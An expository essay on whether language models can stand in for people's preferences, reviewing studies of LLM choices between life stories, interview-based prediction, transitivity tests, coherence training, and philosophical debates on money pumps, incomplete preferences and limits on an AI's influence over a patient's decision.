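In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) compared how a language model and Americans chose between complete life stories, presented in pairs. A research assistant wrote 28 stories, half about women and half about men, covering work, family, hobbies and death. One published example, not used in the experiment, describes Mia, who plays folk music with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis.

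The researchers paired stories about people of the same sex with broadly similar incomes, then varied the details at random. Each person died at an age between 60 and 90, with a household income between two-thirds and four-thirds of what was typical for their occupation. A quarter of the pairs mentioned hardship at work, such as stress or irregular hours, in one of the two stories. Another random quarter mentioned good health. Since the rest of the story stayed the same, the researchers could measure how much each detail mattered. They created 21,270 different pairs.

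In spring 2025, people recruited online read about six pairs of lives and answered the question "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" for each pair. Many returned about four weeks later to judge six pairs, including one they had seen before. The researchers excluded anyone who rushed or failed checks for AI use, and weighted the remaining 2,907 people to match American adults on age, gender, race, education and income.

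GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's frontier model, received the same pairs. The prompt told the model that it was an adult American and asked which life it would prefer, not how survey respondents would answer. In one version it had to answer A or B immediately, and in another it could reason first. The survey results were still unpublished, so it couldn't have learned them in training.

| Chooser | Agrees with a random person | Agrees with its own earlier choice |
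|---|---|---|
| Another person | 61% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4, answering immediately | 66% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 68% | 94% |

GPT-5.4's choice therefore predicts a person's choice better than another person's choice does. This doesn't require insight into individuals. If 80% of people prefer one of two lives, two random people agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but someone who always names the more popular life agrees with a random person 80% of the time.

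People's answers are also noisy. Abdel Haq and colleagues assume that a person answers at random with probability ν and otherwise gives a fixed preference. The correlation between the person's two answers to the same pair is then (1 − ν)², so the observed correlation of 0.49 makes ν about 0.30. After removing this noise, they estimate that in an average pair, 80% of people prefer one life and 20% the other. They also estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when answering immediately and 92% when reasoning, and guessed in the rest. These figures are rough, with standard errors of about 12 percentage points.

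### What a longer life is worth

A utility function also needs the trade-offs between income, longevity and working conditions. The researchers estimated these by dividing each detail's effect on choices by the effect of income. Random answers weaken all the effects equally, so they don't change the ratios.

Income affected GPT-5.4's immediate answers 1.27 times as strongly as it affected people's, and longevity 1.84 times as strongly. The ratio of these effects implies that GPT-5.4 valued longevity, relative to income, about 44% more than people did. The table gives the same comparison for other versions.

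| Model | Agrees with a random person | Value of longevity, compared with people's | Value of avoiding hardship at work, compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, answering immediately | 66% | +44% | −32% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 68% | +126% | +75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66% | −31% | −31% |

Abdel Haq and colleagues couldn't reject the hypothesis that GPT-5.4's immediate answers imply the same values as people's. But the 95% interval for longevity runs from about 2% below people's valuation to 91% above it, so the model might value extra years nearly twice as much as people do. GPT-4.1 agrees with people as often as GPT-5.4 does but appears to undervalue longevity, which suggests that a model can predict most choices while getting the trade-offs wrong.

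The comparison of whole stories was more encouraging, because GPT-5.4 and Americans largely liked the same lives. The researchers estimated how much income each of the 28 stories was worth, setting aside the details they had varied. The model's immediate answers accounted for 84% of the variation in people's valuations, and the two sets of values had the same scale.

The order of the stories also mattered. People slightly favoured the story they saw first, while GPT-5.4's immediate answers favoured the second about five times as strongly. Randomising the order removes this bias from an average but not from a single decision.

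### From the average to one person

These results support using a model to estimate what most people would prefer, for example to test a survey before paying to run it. They give much weaker support for using a model to predict what any one person would prefer. Even a model that always identified the majority's preference would be wrong about a fifth of people in an average pair. If the same people are often in the minority, perhaps because they care unusually little about living long, the model would often be wrong about them.

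The researchers told GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children. They then added the respondent's answers to eight questions about attitudes, such as how much they wanted a long life and how willing they were to take risks. The model changed many of its choices, but its agreement with the respondents stayed between 66% and 68%. Respondents' own choices from four weeks earlier matched 74% of the time, so the model did not capture something stable about individuals.

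This would matter for Hibbard's modelled people, because the system averages their separate ratings. If a stand-in gives everyone the majority's preference, an 80–20 split becomes unanimity, and any extra weight for the worst off has no effect. Abdel Haq and colleagues also can't yet tell whether the model has learned what people want or only the biases they share.

### Interviewing the person

A model could learn more about someone by asking them questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), models did this through open-ended conversation. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) found that pairwise questions worked better when a program tracked what was still uncertain about the person than when the language model chose the questions unaided.

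In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) tested whether a long interview helps predict moral and personal decisions. A language model interviewed 46 adults in writing for about an hour. It asked ten open questions on set psychological topics, then three to five follow-ups based on the answers. Participants then responded to 25 dilemmas, and GPT-5 tried to predict their choices.

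| Information given to GPT-5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| Answers to the ten set questions | 39.5% |
| The whole interview | 40.0% |
| The interviewer's summary | 38.8% |

Always guessing the most common answer among the other participants would have scored 40.7%. Twenty-six people also answered four fixed follow-up questions, the same for everyone. Accuracy was 40.2% with the tailored follow-ups and 39.4% with the fixed ones, a difference that chance could easily explain.

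To find out why, the researchers had another model check the 453 wrong predictions on multiple-choice dilemmas against the transcripts. In 85% of cases, it found nothing that favored the person's actual choice over the alternatives. The interviews did raise GPT-5's accuracy at identifying people's personality types from 33% to 54%, but knowing that someone is conscientious isn't enough to predict whether they would report a friend.

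The sample was small, and the dilemmas came before the fixed follow-ups, so they may have influenced the follow-up answers. Still, Su and colleagues cite a larger literature with similar results, including a preregistered marketing experiment in which tailored interviews predicted people's ratings no better than fixed questionnaires. Asking about the trade-offs themselves would probably help. *Is That Clear?* (2026) uses questions like this, with two possible answers that each have a benefit and a downside. Each question is a small constructed choice, and the person's answer bears directly on the decision.

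The interviewer might also sway people. Its follow-ups quoted participants' own words and picked out inconsistencies, which could well prompt someone to tidy up their views before reaching the dilemmas. Since everyone had the interview first, the experiment can't show whether this happened. Randomly choosing half the participants to answer the dilemmas before the interview would show it. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), most respondents felt that an AI interview captured their views much better than a standard survey did, although many would still choose the survey next time. But people could also feel that an interview captured views they had formed during it, so asking them how it went can't replace the randomized test.

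### Whether the stand-in has a single ranking

A model that predicts people fairly well may still give contradictory answers. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven open-weight models on pairs of items from four sets of 50. The models picked the funnier joke, the bigger city, the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life, or which of two people in the path of a runaway car to sacrifice. The researchers asked every question in both orders and four wordings, with random letters as labels for the options.

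The test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a language model picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, its rate of picking A over C must be at least the higher of those two rates. For example, if it picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it must pick A over C at least 90% of the time, and a rate of 80% would fall short by 10 percentage points. The Bradley–Terry model always meets this condition, as does any other choice model that gives each option a fixed score and adds independent noise from the same distribution to every score.

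To estimate how large the shortfalls would be by chance alone, the researchers ranked the options by Borda count, fitted a curve on which an option's chance of winning rises with its lead in that ranking, and simulated 1,000 sets of choices from the curve. The models' real choices fell short by more than the simulated ones in every task, even when the wording and order were held fixed. The excess averaged between 2.6 and 9.2 percentage points for the choices about whom to sacrifice, but was only 0.02 points for one model's comparisons of cities.

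Some violations were cycles. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model switches between several rankings, each coherent, much as the academic adviser's ranking changed with the day of the week. This is plausible because language models learn from millions of authors who disagree. A statistical model with up to five rankings generally predicted new choices at least as well as one with a single ranking. When the researchers applied it to human choices in the car dilemmas, they found one ranking, with a weight of 59%, that protects children and pregnant women, and another, with a weight of 26%, that protects doctors and executives.

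This explanation doesn't cover every case. Google's Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the car dilemmas, yet its choices still failed the test. Choices based on a single ranking can fail if errors are more likely on some pairs than on others, as in Birnbaum's example of a person with a fixed ranking. Some of the extra rankings are also plainly mistakes. Denver is 19th in the country by population, but DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one.

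An earlier benchmark gave more reassuring results. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) gave ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models 60,000 choices between lotteries, many based on Tversky's. They applied two standards that psychologists had used on people. Tversky's standard is based on majority choices, while Regenwetter and colleagues' standard allows for changing rankings. Of 600 statistical comparisons, only 11 gave substantial evidence of a violation of transitivity. Seven came from one small model, and all 11 came from versions trained to chat or follow instructions.

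The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Choice rates of 90%, 60% and 80% fail Chawla and colleagues' condition but meet both of Song and colleagues' standards. They meet the first because the majority choices rank A, B, C, and the second because the rates around the cycle add up to only 1.7. A model that switches between coherent rankings meets the second standard by definition. Song and colleagues also had only 20 answers for each pair in each comparison, so they could have missed small violations.

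Coherent preferences require more than transitivity. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. The models' rankings were almost perfectly consistent, but adding a clearly worse third investment or changing the position of an option could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. These shifts changed the model's choice only when it was nearly indifferent, but those choices reveal the most about how it weighs return against risk.

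### What a forced answer records

When Song and colleagues let one Llama model write freely, it wrote that it chose the first gamble, then the second, then neither, and then that it couldn't choose. In response, they limited every model to a single token (a word or part of a word), after which each answer looked like a preference.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses a common type of question, which describes two states of the world and asks which one the model would prefer. One version allows only "A" or "B" as an answer. A person might find this question senseless, pick a letter just to finish, and never act on the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues would call that answer a non-attitude, and a model's answer may be one too.

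Researchers who use forced choices reply that someone with no preference will pick each option about equally often, so the fitted scores will correctly show indifference. They add that meaningless answers wouldn't form a coherent pattern. This is a good answer to the worry about random picks, but it doesn't address answers that are consistent only within the format. For example, a model might always pick A when asked a bare question, yet act differently in the middle of a long task or when a user has given it a goal.

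In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimated models' preferences from 15 standard elicitation tasks. They then tested whether these preferences predicted how the models played three games that set their own payoff against the welfare of others and the environment. The preferences did not consistently predict play. Estimates from one game did help to predict play in the others, so the models' behaviour had some stable pattern that the standard tasks did not capture.

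More answer options would remove some of the empty choices. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds "equal preference" and "depends / cannot decide" to the usual two. The main test of a stand-in, though, is whether its answers match those of the people it represents. The people in the life-stories study were also choosing between lives they would never lead, so GPT-5.4's agreement with them is evidence about what people say they would prefer, and perhaps not about what they would do.

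### Training a model to be coherent

Developers could also use training to remove the contradictions. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes penalties that a computer can calculate from a model's own answers, without human judgements. These penalties rely on theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's that apply to a finite set of choices.

One penalty measures inconsistency in shopping choices. Suppose apples cost £1 and bananas £2, and a model spends £10 on two apples and four bananas. When the prices swap, it spends £10 on four apples and two bananas. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for £8, so its choices rank each basket above the other. A standard index measures how far the budgets must shrink before this contradiction disappears. Here they must shrink by 20%, from £10 to £8, so the penalty is 0.2. If prices vary at random and the model always spends its whole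 budget, the penalty will almost certainly be zero if some utility function fits all the choices, and positive otherwise.

Andrews would generate many such problems, including rewordings of the same problem, so that a model is also penalized when wording changes its choices. The problems need to be difficult. In an earlier study, GPT-3.5 had an average penalty below 0.003, but the study used only two goods and a limited number of budgets.

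If the penalty is zero, the model's choices fit some utility function, but not necessarily the right one. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, replacing the utility function u with −u reverses every strict preference but still satisfies all the conditions. A stand-in that always preferred the shorter, poorer and harder life would therefore be coherent. Andrews makes the same point and offers the penalties as a supplement to other training signals. Buchanan and Foster show how much preferences can still vary by training an open model towards several preset levels of risk aversion. Its choices matched each target closely.

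A model may be coherent and have agreed with someone so far, yet still have different preferences from theirs. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) consider an assistant that may misread which options a person has in mind. For example, when someone asks for an economics paper, the assistant may have too broad an idea of what counts as economics. They prove that several preference rankings can then explain the same recommendations. All of the assistant's advice might therefore suit the person even though its ranking differs from theirs, and the difference could show once it reads a request correctly.

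Coherence can also make a stand-in less accurate. Some of Butler and Pogrebna's students repeated the same cycle when asked again, and a model trained never to produce cycles would get at least one of their choices wrong. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) instead gives the reward model a separate component for cycles. On one measure in a standard benchmark, this model scored 74.5%, against 73.5% for a Bradley–Terry model.

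If Chawla and colleagues are right, a penalty would push a model that switches between rankings towards one of them. In the car dilemmas, it could settle on the ranking that protects children or the one that protects executives, and either would bring the penalty to zero. The developers would need another reason to choose between them, and the model's answers would no longer show that people disagree.

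## Arguments over whether a coherent utility function speaks for the person

A training penalty can make a language model's preferences coherent, and a form that accepts only rankings can do the same for a person's. Producing coherence in these ways doesn't show why it is worth having, or why the resulting preferences should count as the person's own.

An invented patient, Ruth, has to choose between surgery and radiotherapy for lung cancer. Of every 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the operation and 40 are alive after five years. Of every 100 who have radiotherapy, all survive the treatment and 25 are alive after five years. Ruth chooses surgery after reading a leaflet with these figures. She chooses radiotherapy after reading another leaflet that gives the same facts as deaths: with surgery, 10 die during the operation and 60 within five years, while with radiotherapy nobody dies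 during treatment and 75 die within five years. No utility function over the two treatments fits both choices. A function could fit them if it counted the leaflet as part of the treatment, but the wording doesn't change what either treatment does.

### A money pump with a ten-pence fee

*Money-Pump Arguments* gives the best-known reason to avoid cyclic preferences. The sugar-taker prefers one lump to two, two lumps to three, and three lumps to one. Suppose they have a cup with one lump. They accept a trader's offer to swap it for a cup with three, and then another to swap that for a cup with two. Finally, the trader offers a cup with one lump for the cup with two, plus a fee of ten pence. If the sugar-taker prefers one lump to two by more than ten pence, they accept, and end up with the cup they started with and ten pence less.

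A person who knows about all three offers in advance can avoid this. They can predict that if they hold the cup with two lumps, they will pay to get rid of it. Accepting the second swap therefore means giving up three lumps and ten pence for one lump, and they would rather keep the three lumps. So they accept the first swap, refuse the second and pay nothing.

Gustafsson answers with a different series of offers, in which the fee comes first. The person again starts with one lump.

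| Offer | If they accept | If they decline |
|---|---|---|
| First | Pay ten pence, keep one lump, and trading ends | Go on to the second offer |
| Second | Get two lumps, and trading ends | Go on to the third offer |
| Third | Get three lumps | Keep one lump |

At the third offer, the sugar-taker would choose three lumps over one. Declining the second offer would therefore leave them with three lumps, and since they prefer two, they would accept it. Declining the first offer would then leave them with two lumps, and they would rather pay ten pence for one. This time, looking ahead leads them to pay at once for a cup they could have kept for free by declining every offer.

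They could still escape by resolving to decline all three offers and sticking to it. At the last offer, they would then have to keep the cup with one lump even though they prefer the one with three. Gustafsson rules this out with Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether an option is reasonable at some point depends only on what the person can still reach from there. An earlier resolution therefore gives them no reason to turn down a cup they prefer.

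A clinic could exploit Ruth in a similar way by showing her the leaflets in turn and charging her each time she changes her booking. But Gustafsson treats a money pump as a sign of irrationality only if the person knows the whole set-up in advance. If Ruth knows that both leaflets are coming, she can read them together and make one decision. The threat of fees gives her a reason to settle on a treatment but doesn't help her choose which one.

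### What the argument for independence needs

A money pump against violations of independence has to involve chance. One version splits the second choice in the Allais paradox into two steps. The person draws one of 100 tickets, 89 of which win nothing. If they draw one of the other 11, they choose between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble that pays 500 million with a probability of 10/11. Before the draw, planning to take the certain sum gives them an 11% chance of 100 million, and planning to gamble gives them a 10% chance of 500 million.

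Someone with Allais's preferences wants to gamble before the draw, but once they hold one of the eleven tickets, they may well prefer the certain 100 million. If they foresee this, they will pay a small fee before the draw to commit to the gamble, even though they could choose it for free afterwards.

If they would also gamble after the draw, the trader can use Allais's first choice, in which the 89 tickets pay 100 million instead of nothing. In that choice they prefer the certain sum before the draw, so they will pay to stop themselves from gambling after it.

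The argument works only if the person makes the same choice after the draw in both games, whatever the other 89 tickets would have paid. Decision-Tree Separability guarantees this, because those tickets are no longer in play. The person must also have a preference between the certain sum and the gamble. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), Gustafsson first defends completeness with a separate money pump and then relies on it to argue for the other conditions.

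A person who would hate to turn down a certain fortune could also say that the fee is worth paying, because committing to the gamble early means they never have to refuse a certain 100 million francs. Whether they have wasted their money depends on whether it is reasonable to care about that. Many people who stand by their choices after seeing that they violate independence seem to care about it, so the argument that the fee is wasted is least persuasive to the people it is meant to correct.

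### A cycle with a reason behind it

In *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, Baumann (2022) argues that some preference cycles are not irrational. In the paper's example, Fred sets out to buy a slice of pizza for $2. He then remembers that he could have a plate of spaghetti for $4, and he changes his mind because the extra $2 hardly matters to him. Then he thinks of saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6, and changes his mind again for the same reason. But the saltimbocca costs $4 more than the pizza, which does matter to him, and he isn't fond enough of it to pay that much more. He goes back to the pizza.

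Baumann represents Fred as adding up the differences in taste and in cost for each change.

| Change | Taste | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza to spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Spaghetti to saltimbocca | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca to pizza | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

Every change is an improvement. The differences in taste add up to zero around the circle, as they must if each dish has a fixed value for taste. The differences in cost don't, because Fred judges the size of each price gap and not the prices themselves. Baumann concludes that Fred has no best option, and that he can't be at fault for failing to choose one. Baumann would consider a cycle irrational if Fred cared only about taste.

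In this example, saving $4 counts about 800 times as much as saving $2. Fred might well change his mind if someone pointed out that his two negligible increases add up to the one he minds. But he might not, and people in the Bonn experiment had a similar reason for their cycles, since what they stood to miss depended on which lottery they rejected. Ruth can't defend her switch this way, because both leaflets describe the same two options, surgery and radiotherapy.

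Some of this dispute may come from people wanting different things from a theory of rationality. Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, argues that there is no one true theory that could settle whether transitivity is required, and that the assumption suits some purposes and not others. Veit discusses Paul Anand's comparison of preferences with sports teams. The top team in a league usually beats the second, but a lower team may have the right players to beat the top one. Nobody thinks these results are mistaken, but leagues need a champion, so they count points, much as the Borda count adds up wins. A system that has to order Fred's lunch also needs a rule for choosing, and it can follow one without concluding that Fred made an error.

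### Options that people can't rank

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can either stay in a democratic country and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may have no preference between the two without being indifferent. A £100 grant for staying probably wouldn't make them prefer to stay, whereas it would if they were exactly indifferent.

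Someone who can't compare two options also seems open to exploitation. Suppose the person is offered the £100 grant if they stay. They can't compare this with moving, so they see nothing wrong with trading the offer for a visa to move. They can't compare moving with staying *without* the grant either, so they see nothing wrong with then giving up the visa and staying without the grant. They end up staying, but £100 worse off than if they had kept the first offer.

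Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen's reply, which is that the person can follow a rule of refusing any option worse than one they have already turned down. The person gave up staying with the grant, so they refuse to stay without it, and they keep the visa. Petersen proves that a rule of this kind protects people with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

The rule conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability, since it makes staying without the grant unacceptable because of an offer the person no longer has. Gustafsson would therefore reject the rule, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take its success as a reason to doubt Decision-Tree Separability. Their view seems more plausible, since a person who remembers turning down a better version of an offer has an ordinary reason to refuse a worse one. If so, people can avoid being cheated without ranking democracy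 against security, and a system that records "no preference" may be describing them correctly.

### How much a lost fee matters

Losing ten pence shows that something has gone wrong only if the person steadily prefers to keep the money. The sugar-taker does prefer to keep it, but also considered every swap an improvement. They could conclude that the loss counts against the swaps, or that the swaps justified the loss. The inconsistency alone doesn't determine which judgement they should trust.

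Most people have a good reason to trust their preference about money. They use money for many things, and their preferences about it mostly agree, while a cycle over three cups of coffee has no such support from other preferences. This reason is weaker when the choice matters far more than the fee. If someone had a cycle over three cancer treatments, the ten pence would hardly matter to them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that keeping all of one's preferences coherent has its own drawbacks, which may outweigh the benefits.

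### Fit, endorsement and benefit

Suppose a system shows Ruth both leaflets and asks her to choose one treatment. She picks surgery every time it asks, so a function that gives surgery 1 and radiotherapy 0 fits her answers. This fit doesn't establish that Ruth endorses the function, meaning that she would accept its rankings if she understood how the system had reached them. Neither the fit nor her endorsement would establish that acting on the function would be good for her.

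A utility function can fit Ruth's answers without her endorsing it. If the system had only ever used the survival leaflet, the same numbers would have fitted every answer, but she might have rejected them on seeing the other leaflet.

Ruth can also endorse a choice that is bad for her. The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that satisfying someone's preferences doesn't necessarily make them better off, even when the preferences are informed and rational. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, report two of his reasons: people may hold false beliefs, and they may knowingly act against their own interests. Ruth might refuse surgery because she wrongly believes it spreads cancer, or because a long recovery would burden her family. In the second case she has made no mistake, and a system that overruled her for her own good would ignore what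 she wants.

### A rational agent inside the person

The argument for using reconsidered choices is that they come closer to what people would want after full deliberation. Hausman defines a preference as a ranking that takes account of everything the person considers relevant. By that definition, Ruth's two quick answers are at most attempts at a preference, and reading both leaflets should improve them. The experiments on revised choices give this argument some support, although many participants said they revised their choices because what they wanted had changed.

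Sometimes the person can't be asked to reconsider. Infante and colleagues discuss a method by Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker for a doctor whose patient is unconscious and has left conflicting answers to a survey. The doctor fits the answers to a model that allows for distorted probabilities and for a stronger reaction to losses than to gains. The doctor then removes both effects, assuming that they are errors and that the patient's real preferences satisfy expected utility theory, and uses what remains to choose for the patient.

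Infante and colleagues object that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also unlimited information, intelligence, memory and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. If those facts don't settle which is better overall, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is in front. Removing every error from Joe's thinking might therefore leave his choices just as dependent on the display.

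The same could be true of Ruth. She may understand that the leaflets agree and still have no settled view on how much risk of dying next week is worth a better chance of being alive in five years. If so, there is no correct answer behind the two she gave, but the doctor's formula would still produce an answer.

Hausman replied that we can often identify what someone really prefers without assuming an inner agent. In his example, reported in *‘On the Econ within’* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), if Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we can infer that he prefers fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answer that Joe's regrets may depend on context too. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but in the cafeteria he might equally regret having brought too little money to buy it. Asking Joe which preference is truly his doesn't help if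 his answer also changes with the setting.

Hausman seems right about cases in which the person would regret the same choice however the options were described, and a system can check for this. It could ask Ruth, after each leaflet, how she would feel about having chosen the other treatment. If she would regret radiotherapy whichever leaflet she had just read, that is good evidence that she wants surgery, but the objection still holds if her regret changes with the wording.

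### More than one way to become coherent

In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) makes a related argument that applies even without assuming an inner rational agent. It concerns people whose wishes are vague or don't settle how to weigh one thing against another. She grants that such people ought to have coherent preferences, and that a corrected set could describe what they *ought* to prefer rather than what they already prefer deep down, but she argues that it doesn't follow that only one set is correct. Ruth could become coherent by choosing surgery under both wordings or radiotherapy under both, and her existing wishes may not favour either. Someone with Allais's preferences could likewise satisfy independence in a cautious or a bold way.

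Thoma warns that whoever builds the measure will then fill the gap with their own values. Economists who study nudges tend to assume that people really want the healthier snack, and she argues that formulas like the one for the unconscious patient impose a particular attitude to risk. One alternative is to leave the ranking incomplete wherever a person's choices vary with context and no clear mistake explains the variation. Another is to use an outside standard, such as health, and admit that it doesn't come from the person.

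Thoma notes that economists could ask people to settle their preferences, but considers this impractical on a large scale. It is more practical for an AI system that already talks to its users. Even then, Ruth might pick surgery just to have an answer. The utility function would fit her choice, and she might endorse it as a way of getting on with her treatment, but Thoma argues that what is good for Ruth could remain indeterminate as long as her underlying wishes are vague.

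### Recording reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the problem begins with treating preferences as basic. A preference records that one option is better than another, but not why. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values such as honesty, health or beauty, and that a system needs these to predict what someone would want in a new situation. They propose modelling a decision in three stages, in which the person evaluates the options on each value separately, then weighs the values against each other as far as they can, and finally chooses. The weighing can differ between contexts and may leave some options unranked.

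Suppose Ruth prefers radiotherapy to surgery because her daughter is getting married in June and she is afraid of dying on the operating table before then. A system that records only her preference has no basis for expecting it to change after the wedding. If it also recorded her reason, it would have one, and it could ask whether the surgery could wait until then.

Reasons don't fully solve the problem, however. The deaths leaflet may have changed Ruth's choice by making her fear of the operation weigh more, in which case the system would find the same instability in how she weighs her reasons. People also give reasons they didn't have, as when the participants explained why they had chosen a face they had in fact rejected. The system would need to check whether a stated reason predicts later choices.

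Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still think a utility function can work for a limited task such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one value for another. For a general assistant, they would replace the user's preferences with standards for what a good assistant should do, negotiated by the people affected. Such a standard could require the assistant to show patients both leaflets. It would apply to Ruth even if she had no preference about leaflets, but it wouldn't settle which treatment she should have.

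### Governing the influence of the questions

If people form preferences while answering, the system that asks the questions helps shape the answers. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, therefore ask what kinds of influence to allow. In their model, a person's preferences and beliefs change over time in response to what the AI does and how its designers have it present information. The AI must satisfy five constraints while trying to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate.

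| Constraint | What it requires | What it might mean for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Limit conflict between momentary wants, goals, identity and values | Don't inflame her fear of the operation against her wish for more years |
| Reflective endorsement | Limit how much the person later wishes things had gone differently | She should still approve of the choice afterwards |
| Bounded influence | Limit how far and how fast preferences move | Don't push her much further than a good doctor would |
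| Epistemic integrity | Don't increase factual errors that shape preferences | She should understand the odds at least as well as before |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep options open when it is unclear what the person wants | If waiting is safe, don't rush her into surgery |

"Coherence" here means agreement between different layers of a person's motivation, such as urges and long-term commitments. Someone could be coherent in this sense and still violate the independence axiom.

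Bounded influence compares the person's expected preferences with those they would have under some baseline, such as a consultation with a doctor. If d₀, d₁, …, d_T are the distances between the two at each point in time, the constraint is

d₀ + d₁ + … + d_T ≤ B, with every d_t ≤ δ

where B limits the total influence and δ limits its speed. In Ruth's case, everything depends on the baseline. If the doctor would have used the survival leaflet, a system that uses the deaths leaflet has moved her towards radiotherapy. If the doctor would have used the deaths leaflet, the system that uses the survival leaflet has moved her towards surgery. The formula measures the distance from the doctor's wording but can't show that the doctor's wording was neutral.

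Reflective endorsement has a different problem. The system judges the outcome by the preferences the person has at the end, so it could make Ruth approve of almost anything by changing her enough. This is why reflective endorsement also needs the limit on influence. In addition, if designers estimated endorsement by asking surviving patients, surgery would look better than it is, because the ten in a hundred who die during it can't be asked.

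Kanwal and Tran offer the constraints as a starting point and don't specify the baseline, the distances or the limits. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when a person's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination, and that someone has to decide which changes count as improvements. They also suggest that systems with small, temporary effects on people may need only simpler models. A leaflet would normally be one of these, but in Ruth's case it determines which treatment she has.
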